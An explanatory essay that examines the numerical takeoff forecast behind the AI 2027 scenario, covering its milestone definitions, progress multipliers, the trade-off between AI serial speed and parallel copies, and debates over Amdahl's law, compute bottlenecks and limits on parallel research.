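# Serial Speed, Parallel Copies and Research Taste in the AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast

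## What does the AI 2027 takeoff forecast predict, and how does it calculate it?

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its AI research and develop into a superintelligence before the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had posted an earlier forecast of the next five years in AI, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got most of it right, with misses such as the US restrictions on chip exports, which he predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. The AI 2027 story branches into different endings, and its appendices contain the numerical forecasts behind it, as the interviewer Daniel Filan describes in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

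*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), an appendix to AI 2027, estimates the length of takeoff, the period between an AI that can do all the coding in AI research and an AI far better than people at every kind of mental work. Its median estimate is about one year, with very wide uncertainty. It assumes that the coding AI arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. A separate appendix covers whether that date is likely.

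Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that the computing power ("compute") used for training stops growing. AI improves through hardware, which supplies more compute, and through software, the algorithms and data that turn a given amount of compute into a more capable system. They concentrate on software because its feedback loop is shorter. A company can use a better algorithm in its next AI almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. They ask whether software alone could produce vast improvement within months or a few years, which they call a software-driven intelligence explosion. Real companies would keep adding compute, and they list the omission of this growth as a limitation of their model. Taken by itself, the omission makes the forecast slower.

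### The four milestones

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast divides AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring an experiment. Selection means thinking of ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. Research taste is skill at selection. The forecast predicts that AI will master implementation sooner, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether a research idea was good.

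The starting milestone, the superhuman coder (SC), covers only implementation. In the forecast's main case, elite human scientists still decide what to try, and large teams of AIs carry it out. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many SCs as it has human researchers, and each completes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The SCs running at the same time are called parallel copies. Serial speed is how much faster one AI completes a task than a human does, not how fast it writes or "thinks". At 30 times human speed, a job that takes the best coder 30 hours takes the AI one hour, not counting time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

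A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for speed and number of copies across all AI research, including research taste, so people are no longer needed for any part of the work.

By definition, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has a lead over the company's best researcher that is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, counted in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, which is two doublings, the SIAR's work is worth four doublings more than the best researcher's, or 16 times as much. The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends roughly the same idea to every cognitive task, but compares the AI with the best and median professionals in a whole field instead of one company.

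The two factors of 30 are part of the milestones' definitions, not predictions of how fast or how numerous AIs will be. An AI that falls short of them has not reached the milestone. Both factors stay the same from the SC to the SIAR, so by definition these milestones differ in skill. The forecast therefore needs a way to estimate how much faster research goes as skill rises.

### The progress multiplier

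The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the leading AI project, one where researchers use AI as they normally would to speed up their work on algorithms and one where they may not. Neither version may add more than a trivial amount of compute, on the order of 1%. If one week of progress with AI equals five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5.

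Because AI research studies AI systems, the without-AI condition still lets human researchers run experiments on AIs. They may also use AIs in a fixed role, such as producing synthetic training data, but may not have them propose or code experiments or improve the training process. The comparison uses the human workforce OpenBrain would have if hiring had followed its earlier trend, because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing people, with no change in its AIs.

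The multiplier takes into account shortages of compute for experiments, so it is much lower than 30 times 30. Research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, but the forecast includes that effect in a second input, the human-only time. This is how long human researchers without AI help would need to get from one milestone to the next on fixed hardware. The table gives both inputs and the dates that follow from them. Brackets show 80% intervals, and the last column refers to the ending of the story in which the AI companies keep racing.

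| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median human-only time to next milestone | Projected median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
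| ASI | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The multiplier of 5 is based on a breakdown of how fast coding helps a research team, and the multiplier of 25 mainly on surveys of AI researchers. The two largest multipliers are based on estimates of the value of better research taste. The story reaches ASI four months before the forecast's median because the authors settled the plot first and then kept adjusting their numbers. They consider the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

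The human-only times come from casework and arithmetic. For the gap from SC to SAR, the AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast considers what the coder might lack. It gives a 15% chance that the coder lacks nothing and is already a SAR, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. It gives 25% to the case where the coder needs new training environments that use no more compute than the old ones, which human engineers might build in about two years. Another 30% goes to the case where the new environments need a lot more compute, and researchers have to wait for more efficient algorithms to make up the difference. The last 30% goes to a scientific obstacle, such as an architecture that learns too slowly from data. Each of these last two cases gets about five years. The forecast justifies "years but not decades" by noting that AI has got past many similar barriers in the last ten years.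 This is a reasonable argument for the order of magnitude, but not for much more.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates the next gap, from SAR to SIAR, by proportion. It assumes that humans would need ten years of research effort to build an AI equal to the median researcher and about five more to reach a SAR, so total effort grows by half, from 10 to 15 years. The jump to a SIAR is by definition twice as big, so total effort must grow by half twice over, from 15 to nearly 34 years, which makes the gap about 19 years. The gap from SIAR to ASI is given a median of 1.5 jumps of that size, starting from a much larger total of past effort, and its median in the simulation is 95 years. Small changes in these guesses compound, which is why the upper end of the interval is a million years. The forecast says this figure is probably too high.

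### From human-only time to calendar time

The median human-only times add up to 118 years. The core of the forecast's calculation is compressing them into about one year.

If the multiplier stayed at 25 all the way from SAR to SIAR, the 19 years would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. But the AIs get better as the work proceeds, so the multiplier climbs towards 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland handled this with a simulation, and describe the climb only by saying that they interpolate exponentially between the two values. The formula here is a reconstruction of that simulation and does not appear in their text. Call the human-only time T, the multiplier at the start m₁ and the multiplier at the end m₂. Assume that each equal share of the work raises the multiplier by the same factor. When a fraction x of the work is complete, the multiplier is m₁(m₂/m₁)ˣ, and the next small slice of work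 takes its human-only time divided by that number. Summing the slices from x = 0 to x = 1 gives:

calendar time = T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

The calendar time from SAR to SIAR is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.30 years. From SIAR to ASI it is 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) / ln 8, or about 0.16 years. Both match the published medians. From SC to SAR, four human-only years become 0.40 calendar years, or about 0.34 after allowing for the 15% chance that the gap is zero. The published figure is 0.3.

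The three published medians add up to about nine months, but the median date for ASI is thirteen months after March 2027. The two figures are consistent because the distributions have long tails on the slow side, and when several such quantities are added, the median of the total is larger than the sum of the medians. The 80% interval for SAR to SIAR, printed as 0.04 to 56 years, seems to contain an error. The formula converts 380 human-only years to 5.9 years, and the forecast's summary table has the interval for the SIAR's arrival ending in 2034, so the 56 was probably meant to be 5.6.

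In this calculation, the first half of the work between SAR and SIAR takes almost twelve weeks and the second half less than four. Halving all four multipliers would double every calendar time, yet the simulation treats them as exactly known. All the spread in the projected dates comes from the human-only times, so the intervals, though already wide, leave out one of the two main sources of uncertainty. The AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast acknowledges this omission and attributes it to lack of time.

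Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters from FutureSearch, whose combined estimate for SC to SAR was 0.55 years, with a range from zero to 2.1. Three of them estimated the gap from SAR to SIAR, assuming that the SAR arrives in 2027. Their estimate was one year (0.1 to 2.1), about three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. But they thought humans alone would need only 11.5 years to cross that gap, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. With multipliers rising from 25 to 250, those 11.5 years of research would take about nine weeks. For the same research to take a year, AI would have to speed it up by only about 11.5 times on average, less than half of what Kokotajlo and Lifland assume at the start of the gap. The disagreement appears to be about how much AIs speed up research, rather than how much research remains, although three forecasters are a tiny sample and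 medians given separately need not be consistent with each other.

The forecast's arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are guesses. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they consider unavoidable because there is so little evidence to extrapolate from.

### What the authors forecast now

The same month, the team replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers both the arrival of automated coding and the takeoff after it, allows compute to grow, and calls the progress multiplier "uplift". With Lifland's settings, the median takeoff from SC to ASI is slower than in the AI 2027 forecast, though the model still gives a 38% chance of one at least as fast as the old median. The takeoff's start date also changed, to December 2031, when the SC arrives with those settings at their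 medians.

Since then, the forecast dates have moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. This milestone, the automated coder, is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers, which is a somewhat lower bar than the SC. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The AI Futures Project estimated at that point that real progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 story. It also added the time needed to retrain models to its calculations, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

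The latest dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From this, the update calculates that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. All the authors now expect a SAR to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. They give a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work, which they call top-expert-dominating AI, will follow before 2028.

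These dates are not exactly comparable with the ones in the table because the milestones are defined differently. A SAR now means roughly an AI workforce that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This definition no longer includes the factors of 30. A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts, which is a lower standard than ASI.

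Others are less sure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the later part of the takeoff, arguing that METR's measurements of progress towards automating AI research are no evidence of how easily an automated researcher leads to an AI that excels at everything else. That step might depend on slow data collection in other fields. Kokotajlo and Lifland originally estimated that it would be about half the size of the jump from SAR to SIAR, guessing that much of the skill would transfer.

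## How much progress does the forecast get from faster AIs and from more copies?

The definitions of the SC and the SAR require both 30 times human speed and 30 times as many workers. On a fixed number of chips, though, a company can increase one only by reducing the other. In *Compute Forecast*, another appendix to AI 2027, Dean (2025) calculates this trade-off for a chip that he expects the leading AI company to have by 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). With 1,000 of these chips, the company could run 440,000 copies of the model at 45 tokens, or fragments of words, per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but reduces total output from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, a factor of about 15.

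Running copies faster reduces the total number that can run, because copies on the same chip share work. To produce the next token, a chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory, about 5 terabytes, but one reading serves every copy on the chip. Each copy also needs about 25 gigabytes for the text it is working on, so 440 copies fill the memory. The chip then reads 16 terabytes for each round of tokens, and at 720 terabytes per second it completes 45 rounds per second. To go faster, Dean spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies. Together the chips read the parameters much faster, but each reading now serves ten copies instead of 440.

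Dean expects the company to settle between these extremes. Using 6% of its compute, it would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in the first quarter of 2027, 400,000 at 290 in the second, 500,000 at 360 in the third and 600,000 at 430 in the fourth, as it adds chips and shrinks the model. In the first quarter the company has about 4,000 chips, which could produce 79 million tokens per second at the slowest setting. The projected deployment produces 69 million, about an eighth less, but each copy runs five times faster.

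This projection assumes that the company values copies and speed about equally throughout 2027, an assumption Dean describes as naive speculation. He expects a slight shift towards speed in 2028, because additional copies will help less and less and new hardware will have had time to reach data centres.

Tokens per second do not measure serial speed directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect 200,000 copies running at about 400 tokens per second to do the work of 50,000 researchers who each finish tasks 30 times faster than the best humans. This workforce is about 30 times the human staff they project for OpenBrain. They still have to convert it into a rate of progress.

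### From faster coding to a multiplier of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an SC would make coding about 100 times faster. A factor of 30 comes from the definition of an SC, and the rest comes from the extra copies and from every copy coding as well as the best engineer. Writing code would then take almost no time, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If the time saved on coding were the only benefit, coding would have to fill about 80% of the research cycle today to give a multiplier of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not assume this, and instead look for ways plentiful coding would let a company learn more from the same experiment compute.

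The largest gain from superhuman coders (SCs) comes from flexible prioritization. A company now splits its chips among several teams, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, raising the best team's share from 20% to 100% makes that team only about 1.5 times faster. With SCs, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one ended and go about five times faster, so the company could put all its compute into the most urgent project for a while. The company could also replace some experiments with smaller ones, catch bugs before a run, stop failed runs early and test more variables at once. However, SCs are copies of each other and may share blind spots.

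| Factor | Speedup from the SC | Further speedup from the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Less wasted compute | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better research taste through quantity | – | 2 to 8 |
| Better research taste through quality | – | 1.5 to 5 |

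Because the factors multiply, the natural midpoint of each range is its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two ends. The midpoints for the SC are 2.12, 1.55, 1.55, 1.28 and 0.89, and their product is about 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives the same figure, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and they round it down to 5. The number would be higher if SCs also built better training environments or helped a little with choosing experiments, and lower if there were unforeseen bottlenecks.

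Another reason for caution is that the same method gives an implausible result for the SAR. Multiplying all the factors in the table gives a SAR multiplier of 417, with an interval of 130 to 1,900, which the AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast sets aside because it "feels too high". It probably is too high, because the factors overlap. For example, stopping a bad experiment early saves nothing if better planning has already cancelled it. The SC's five factors can overlap too, but the forecast keeps their product almost unchanged.

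### The interviews with five researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) provides some evidence on the size of this problem from interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have enough extra compute to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

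The most cautious researcher thought three years of progress would then take two, a speedup of 1.5. The most optimistic thought 60 years of progress would take three, a speedup of 20. The geometric mean of the five answers is about 5, or 3.5 without the most optimistic one. Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, but they disagreed widely about the extent to which better research practice could overcome this constraint. One thought better allocation of people and chips could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, while another thought it would make a project 5% faster. One also pointed out that some techniques work only in large models, which limits how much a company can learn from small experiments. Forethought found the five through its authors' professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast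 progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiplied together the speedups the interviewees gave for separate factors, such as having no bugs or better experiment designs. The log-mean of these products was 14, almost three times the direct answer of 5. If the SC's factors were inflated to the same degree, its multiplier would be about 2 instead of 5.8. That correction is probably too large, because the direct answers covered all AI progress, including progress from growing compute. Doubling the direct answers to isolate software, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do elsewhere, would put the SC's multiplier at about 4.

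To turn the interviews into an estimate for the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the log-mean of 5 and adjust it twice. They double it because software accounts for only about half of current AI progress, so a large software speedup produces an overall speedup about half as large. They then multiply by 2.5, a figure from a separate survey on research ability, because every SAR is as good as the best researcher, whereas the interviewees imagined copies of the whole staff. The result is 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

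### The stepwise estimate

Kokotajlo and Lifland's remaining estimate gives speed and copies separate values. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that making the same researchers faster must help somewhat, even if adding researchers does not. To estimate how much, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company whose employees all work 30 times faster, with everything else unchanged. In one calendar year they get 30 years of working time but only one year's compute, so each working year comes with a thirtieth of the usual compute. The value of the extra speed therefore depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research.

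Kokotajlo and Lifland ran two informal polls on how compute affects the pace of research. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times. AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, with a median of 1.18 times, and also estimated their pace with a tenth of the compute. The six answers to this second question, two of them apparently from one person who answered separately for theoretical and empirical work, ranged from 0.2 to 1 times the current pace, with a median of 0.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this median to 0.4 because researchers at the leading companies probably depend more on compute than safety researchers do.

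To get from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one, they assume that each tenfold cut slows research by the same proportion. If a tenfold cut leaves a fraction s of the original pace, the speed multiplier is:

30 × s^(log 30 / log 10)

The AI 2027 Takeoff Forecast reports that with s = 0.4 the power comes to 0.22, which gives a multiplier of about 7. Correcting an arithmetic error gives a power of 0.26 and a multiplier nearer 8. The choice of s matters much more than this error. The poll's median of 0.6 would give a speed multiplier of about 14, and its lowest answer, 0.2, would give about 3. With the other steps unchanged, the SAR's multiplier would be about 52 with s = 0.6 and about 10 with s = 0.2.

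After making the estimate, the authors remembered that AIs do not need to rest, which arguably makes them 60 or 100 times faster than people, rather than 30 times. Lifland would therefore raise the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, because working round the clock is less useful than thinking faster, and because they had asked only about a tenfold cut in compute. He thought that applying the answers to a hundredfold cut was too large an extrapolation.

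Next, Kokotajlo and Lifland add 30 times as many workers. The extra workers could watch experiments and stop them at the right moment, put more thought into designing and interpreting each one, and pursue work that needs few compute-heavy experiments, such as theory. They estimate the combined effect at a factor of 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6. They arrived at this number by brainstorming, so it has even less evidence behind it than the 7. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies the result by the same 2.5 as before, bringing it to 52.5.

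The forecast then applies a discount for lack of diversity, since a company of near-identical AIs may be worse than a company of equally able but different people. It gives the discount a range of 0.25 to 0.95 in one place and 0.28 to 0.95 in another, and calls this a wild guess. The midpoint is about 0.5 either way. The final estimate is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives some support for the discount. He argues that copies of today's models have highly correlated biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he also expects further training to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, which would turn the discount into a bonus.

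Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25 as the SAR's multiplier partly because their two estimates, 26 and 24, are so close. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates contain the same factor of 2.5 and only the stepwise one includes the diversity discount. The interviewees imagined copies of a varied human staff, so the discount should also apply to their estimate when copies of the best researcher replace that staff. Applying the discount at its midpoint would lower the interview-based estimate to about 12.

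### What doubling speed or copies is worth

The stepwise estimate in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast implies a value for the parallelization penalty, though the forecast has no single parameter for it. If 30 times as many copies make progress 3 times faster, and the relationship is a power law, the exponent is log 3 / log 30, or about 0.32. Running the AIs 30 times faster makes progress 7 times faster, so the exponent for speed is log 7 / log 30, or about 0.57. With these exponents, doubling the number of copies raises the rate of progress by about 25%, and doubling their speed raises it by almost 50%.

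Both exponents already include the shortage of experiment compute, so neither measures how well AIs work together or how useful fast thinking is apart from that shortage. The 7 comes directly from the question about scarce compute, and the 3 assumes that experiments are the bottleneck. Applying a further compute penalty to these figures would count the shortage twice. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the team's replacement model treats experiment compute as a separate input.

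The exponents also provide a check on Dean's guess about what companies would prefer. Going from his slowest setting to his fastest multiplies speed by 30, which raises progress by a factor of 7, but divides the number of copies by 440, which lowers progress by a factor of about 7, so the two extremes give about the same progress. His projected deployment for early 2027 gives about 40% more progress than either, so an even balance between copies and speed fits the forecast's other numbers, though he did not derive it from them.

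In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) compare imaginary companies with equal total compute. The ordinary company has 4,000 researchers and a year to work, while the slow one has 800 researchers, none better than today's median, and a week. They guess that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow one's progress, a speedup of at least 10. They argue that a similar step up from the ordinary company should bring a similar gain. Their automated company has 200,000 top-level researchers and the equivalent of 50 years, and their best guess for its speedup is about 20.

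Greenblatt and Lifland's exponent for copies falls from 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers to 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, which is very close to the 0.32 implied by the forecast. The overall multipliers are much further apart. With the forecast's exponents and its 2.5 for ability, 50 times the speed and 50 times the workers would give a multiplier of about 83. This includes no diversity discount, because Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the AIs have overcome that problem. Part of the gap comes from their speed figure, which includes a factor of 3 for working round the clock. Without that factor, the calculation gives about 44, still more than twice their guess. Lifland co-wrote both works, so the gap probably reflects how rough these guesses are more than any settled disagreement. Trammell considers the effect of adding parallel researchers an important and barely studied empirical question.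 He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring how much further they get.

### If extra copies help less

The factor of 3 for copies has the least support. Halving it to 1.5, the bottom of Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval, halves the stepwise estimate. If the SAR's multiplier also halves, from 25 to 12.5, the SIAR's falls from 250 to 125, because they set it at ten times the SAR's. The 19 human-only years between the two milestones then take about 0.6 calendar years instead of 0.3. The gap from SC to SAR grows by less, from 0.40 to 0.52 years when it is not zero, because the SC's multiplier of 5 comes from a separate breakdown.

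If the extra copies contributed nothing, the SAR's multiplier would be about 8 and the gap from SAR to SIAR would be about 0.9 years. If the factor of 7 for speed were removed instead, the multiplier would be below 4 and the gap would be about two years. The short takeoff therefore depends more on the value of speed than on the value of copies, and the value of speed is based on a handful of answers about working with a tenth of the compute. Even with the human-only time fixed at 19 years, the gap ranges from about eleven months to just under three weeks across the stepwise estimate's 90% interval for the multiplier, which runs from 8 to 139.

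## Do waiting for experiments and coordinating copies limit the speedup?

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the most a job can speed up is one divided by the share of the work that still takes as long as before, even if the rest takes no time at all. A progress multiplier of 25 requires that less than 4% of AI research stays at human speed. The limit is 0.4% for a multiplier of 250 and 0.05% for 2,000, or about one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. These limits get tighter if the rest of the work still takes some time. If it went 30 times faster, the speed in the SAR's definition, and extra copies saved no further time, only about 0.7% of the research could stay at human speed for a multiplier of 25.

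### The dispute over Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, snewman, a user of the forum LessWrong, doubts that AI research can meet these limits. He points out that besides designing, running and analysing experiments, staff collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. He gives the example of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but little help with the last ten, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

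Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simpler version of this objection. They imagined an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no faster than people at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 2 as long as the AI runs the same experiments people would. But the AI could choose experiments that advance the research further. If each one advanced it five times as far, progress would be five times faster even if no step took less time.

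snewman replied that this works only if progress is the product of two factors, how fast experiments go and how good they are, whereas real AI research has many parts that better choices cannot compensate for. He also expects skill at choosing experiments to arrive well after skill at implementing them. That would matter for an early AI such as the SC, but much less for the SAR, which has research taste by definition.

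The more effective reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in the comments on the post. He reads each milestone as describing the AI's weakest skill among those that could hold up the work. An AI that can't help with ten essential activities is not a SAR, because a SAR does the whole job of the best human researchers. A SAR also works 30 times faster, so the cap would rise from 100 to 3,000 even if it were only as good as people at snewman's ten activities and extra copies didn't help with them. Lifland qualified this slightly, writing that a SAR could be worse than people at some activities, but not at many of them and not by much.

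Greenblatt thinks compute is the real constraint. He compares AI research with pure mathematics, which he assumes needs no compute. If there were a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, he expects mathematics would advance more than 1,000 times faster, even though mathematicians, like AI researchers, do many different things. In AI research, the same workforce would have to wait for experiments. Anyone arguing against large multipliers therefore has to show that researchers cannot get around the shortage of compute. Greenblatt suspected that the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, correcting both would make takeoff somewhat slower.

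snewman agreed that his argument had depended mostly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after an AI reached one of them, but concluded that AIs so broadly capable might take longer to build. He still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, since the supply of compute, human experts and real-world data would stay about the same. He also wanted someone to list everything that goes into making a new model. Lifland's instinct was to treat data collection separately, so if it turned out to be the slow part, the forecast would miss the delay.

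The definitions answer the objection to the multipliers, but the difficulty then lies in estimating how long humans alone would take. Because the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 between SC and SAR, each additional ten years of human-only time between them adds about one calendar year. If humans alone would need 20 years to get from SC to SAR instead of four, the gap would be two calendar years, which is longer than the forecast's entire median takeoff.

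### Companies with equal compute

Greenblatt and Lifland's slow-company comparison addresses the remaining question of how much can be achieved with better labour when compute is scarce. The three companies have the same cumulative compute, equal to 10 million H100s (a type of Nvidia chip) running for a year. The last row of the table follows from the other rows.

| | Slow company | Ordinary company | Automated company |
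|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | None above today's median | Today's mixture | All world-class |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher at any moment | About 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The argument depends on symmetry. Most people expect the slow company to achieve far less than the ordinary one, despite its enormous supply of chips. They should therefore expect the automated company to achieve far more than the ordinary one, unless human working speed is special in some way. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and are no better at research than today's median researcher. To these aliens, an ordinary human company would look like an automated one. The aliens would be wrong if they concluded that compute was the bottleneck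 and that extra speed would therefore be of little use. Humans who draw the same conclusion about automated companies need evidence that their own position is different.

Removing labour could harm AI research much more than adding labour helps it, because AI companies have adapted to the labour and compute they have. A company that spends its money sensibly gains about as much from another dollar of chips as from another dollar of salaries, and its researchers choose methods that suit this balance. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much.

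Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that having so little compute per researcher would matter much. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current era of AI in 2012, and the field has made progress at every scale since. Companies have also never been able to balance speed against compute, because they cannot hire employees who think 50 times faster. This history is good evidence against the idea that research works only within a narrow range of compute per researcher. It is weaker evidence about how fast today's research would go with one chip per researcher, because researchers in 2012 were looking for discoveries that small models could reveal. Greenblatt and Lifland do assume that experiments will need much less compute by then because of better algorithms. The automated company could train a model roughly as capable as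 GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100s.

They also admit that a week may be unfairly short for people, who need time to get started on a task and remember where they left off. More importantly for this question, they ask readers to ignore any trouble the slow company would have squeezing its experiments into a week, and to assume that the automated company cannot run a five-year training run during its 50 years. The comparison therefore leaves out the possibility that some experiments take a minimum time however many chips they use.

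### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

This minimum time is one of two reasons Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks existing tools limit how many researchers a project can use at once. He finds it implausible that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed, which standard growth models imply even with diminishing returns. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

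AI experiments have what he calls serial depth, meaning that many of the computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but finishing each one sooner takes faster chips or other technical advances. If a run lasts three weeks, an AI working at 30 times human speed could do about 21 months of human work before seeing the result.

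Coordination is the other limit. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can find different things to do, learn from each other's results and combine their work. AIs have some advantages, since copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time improvement when AIs replace human researchers, but the number who can work together productively would still be finite. Raising that number requires what he calls parallelization technology, such as better systems for managing teams of agents, and developing it is also a research problem.

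In his model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. The effect of automating research then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI researchers, progress accelerates as in the standard models. If it improves more slowly than that supply grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

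For the AI 2027 forecast, the ceiling mainly casts doubt on the factor of 3 for having 30 times as many workers. Serial depth also casts some doubt on the factor of 7 for speed, because that number comes from asking researchers about working with a tenth of their compute, not about experiments that nobody can shorten. Research taste, which Trammell lists as a separate way automation could speed up research, is largely unaffected. This limits the effect on the later part of the forecast, where the multiplier rises because the AIs get better, while the required number of copies stays the same from SC to SIAR. In the standard models, the explosion comes instead from an ever-growing population of AI researchers.

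Trammell suggests running his proposed test of growing teams of agents on a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. All the teams need the same amount of time, because the results would otherwise mix the losses from working in parallel with the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Researchers could see at what team size the agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. If they also kept experiment compute fixed, a team 30 times larger would get about three times as far, based on the forecast's numbers.

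### Labour and compute in the AI Futures Model

The model that replaced the AI 2027 forecast separates the effects of coordination and compute. It raises the amount of parallel coding labour to a power of about 0.5, so 30 times as many coders count as about 5.5 times as much labour. It then combines this labour with experiment compute through a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

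pace of experiments = [a × Cᵖ + (1 − a) × Lᵖ]^(1/p)

C is experiment compute and L is effective coding labour, both measured relative to their starting values, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent p determines how easily one input can replace the other. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, gives the AI Futures Model's median for p as −0.15. A negative p means that with fixed compute, adding coding labour can raise the pace only up to a maximum, whereas at zero enough of either input could make up for any shortage of the other. Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour makes experiments roughly 15 times faster.

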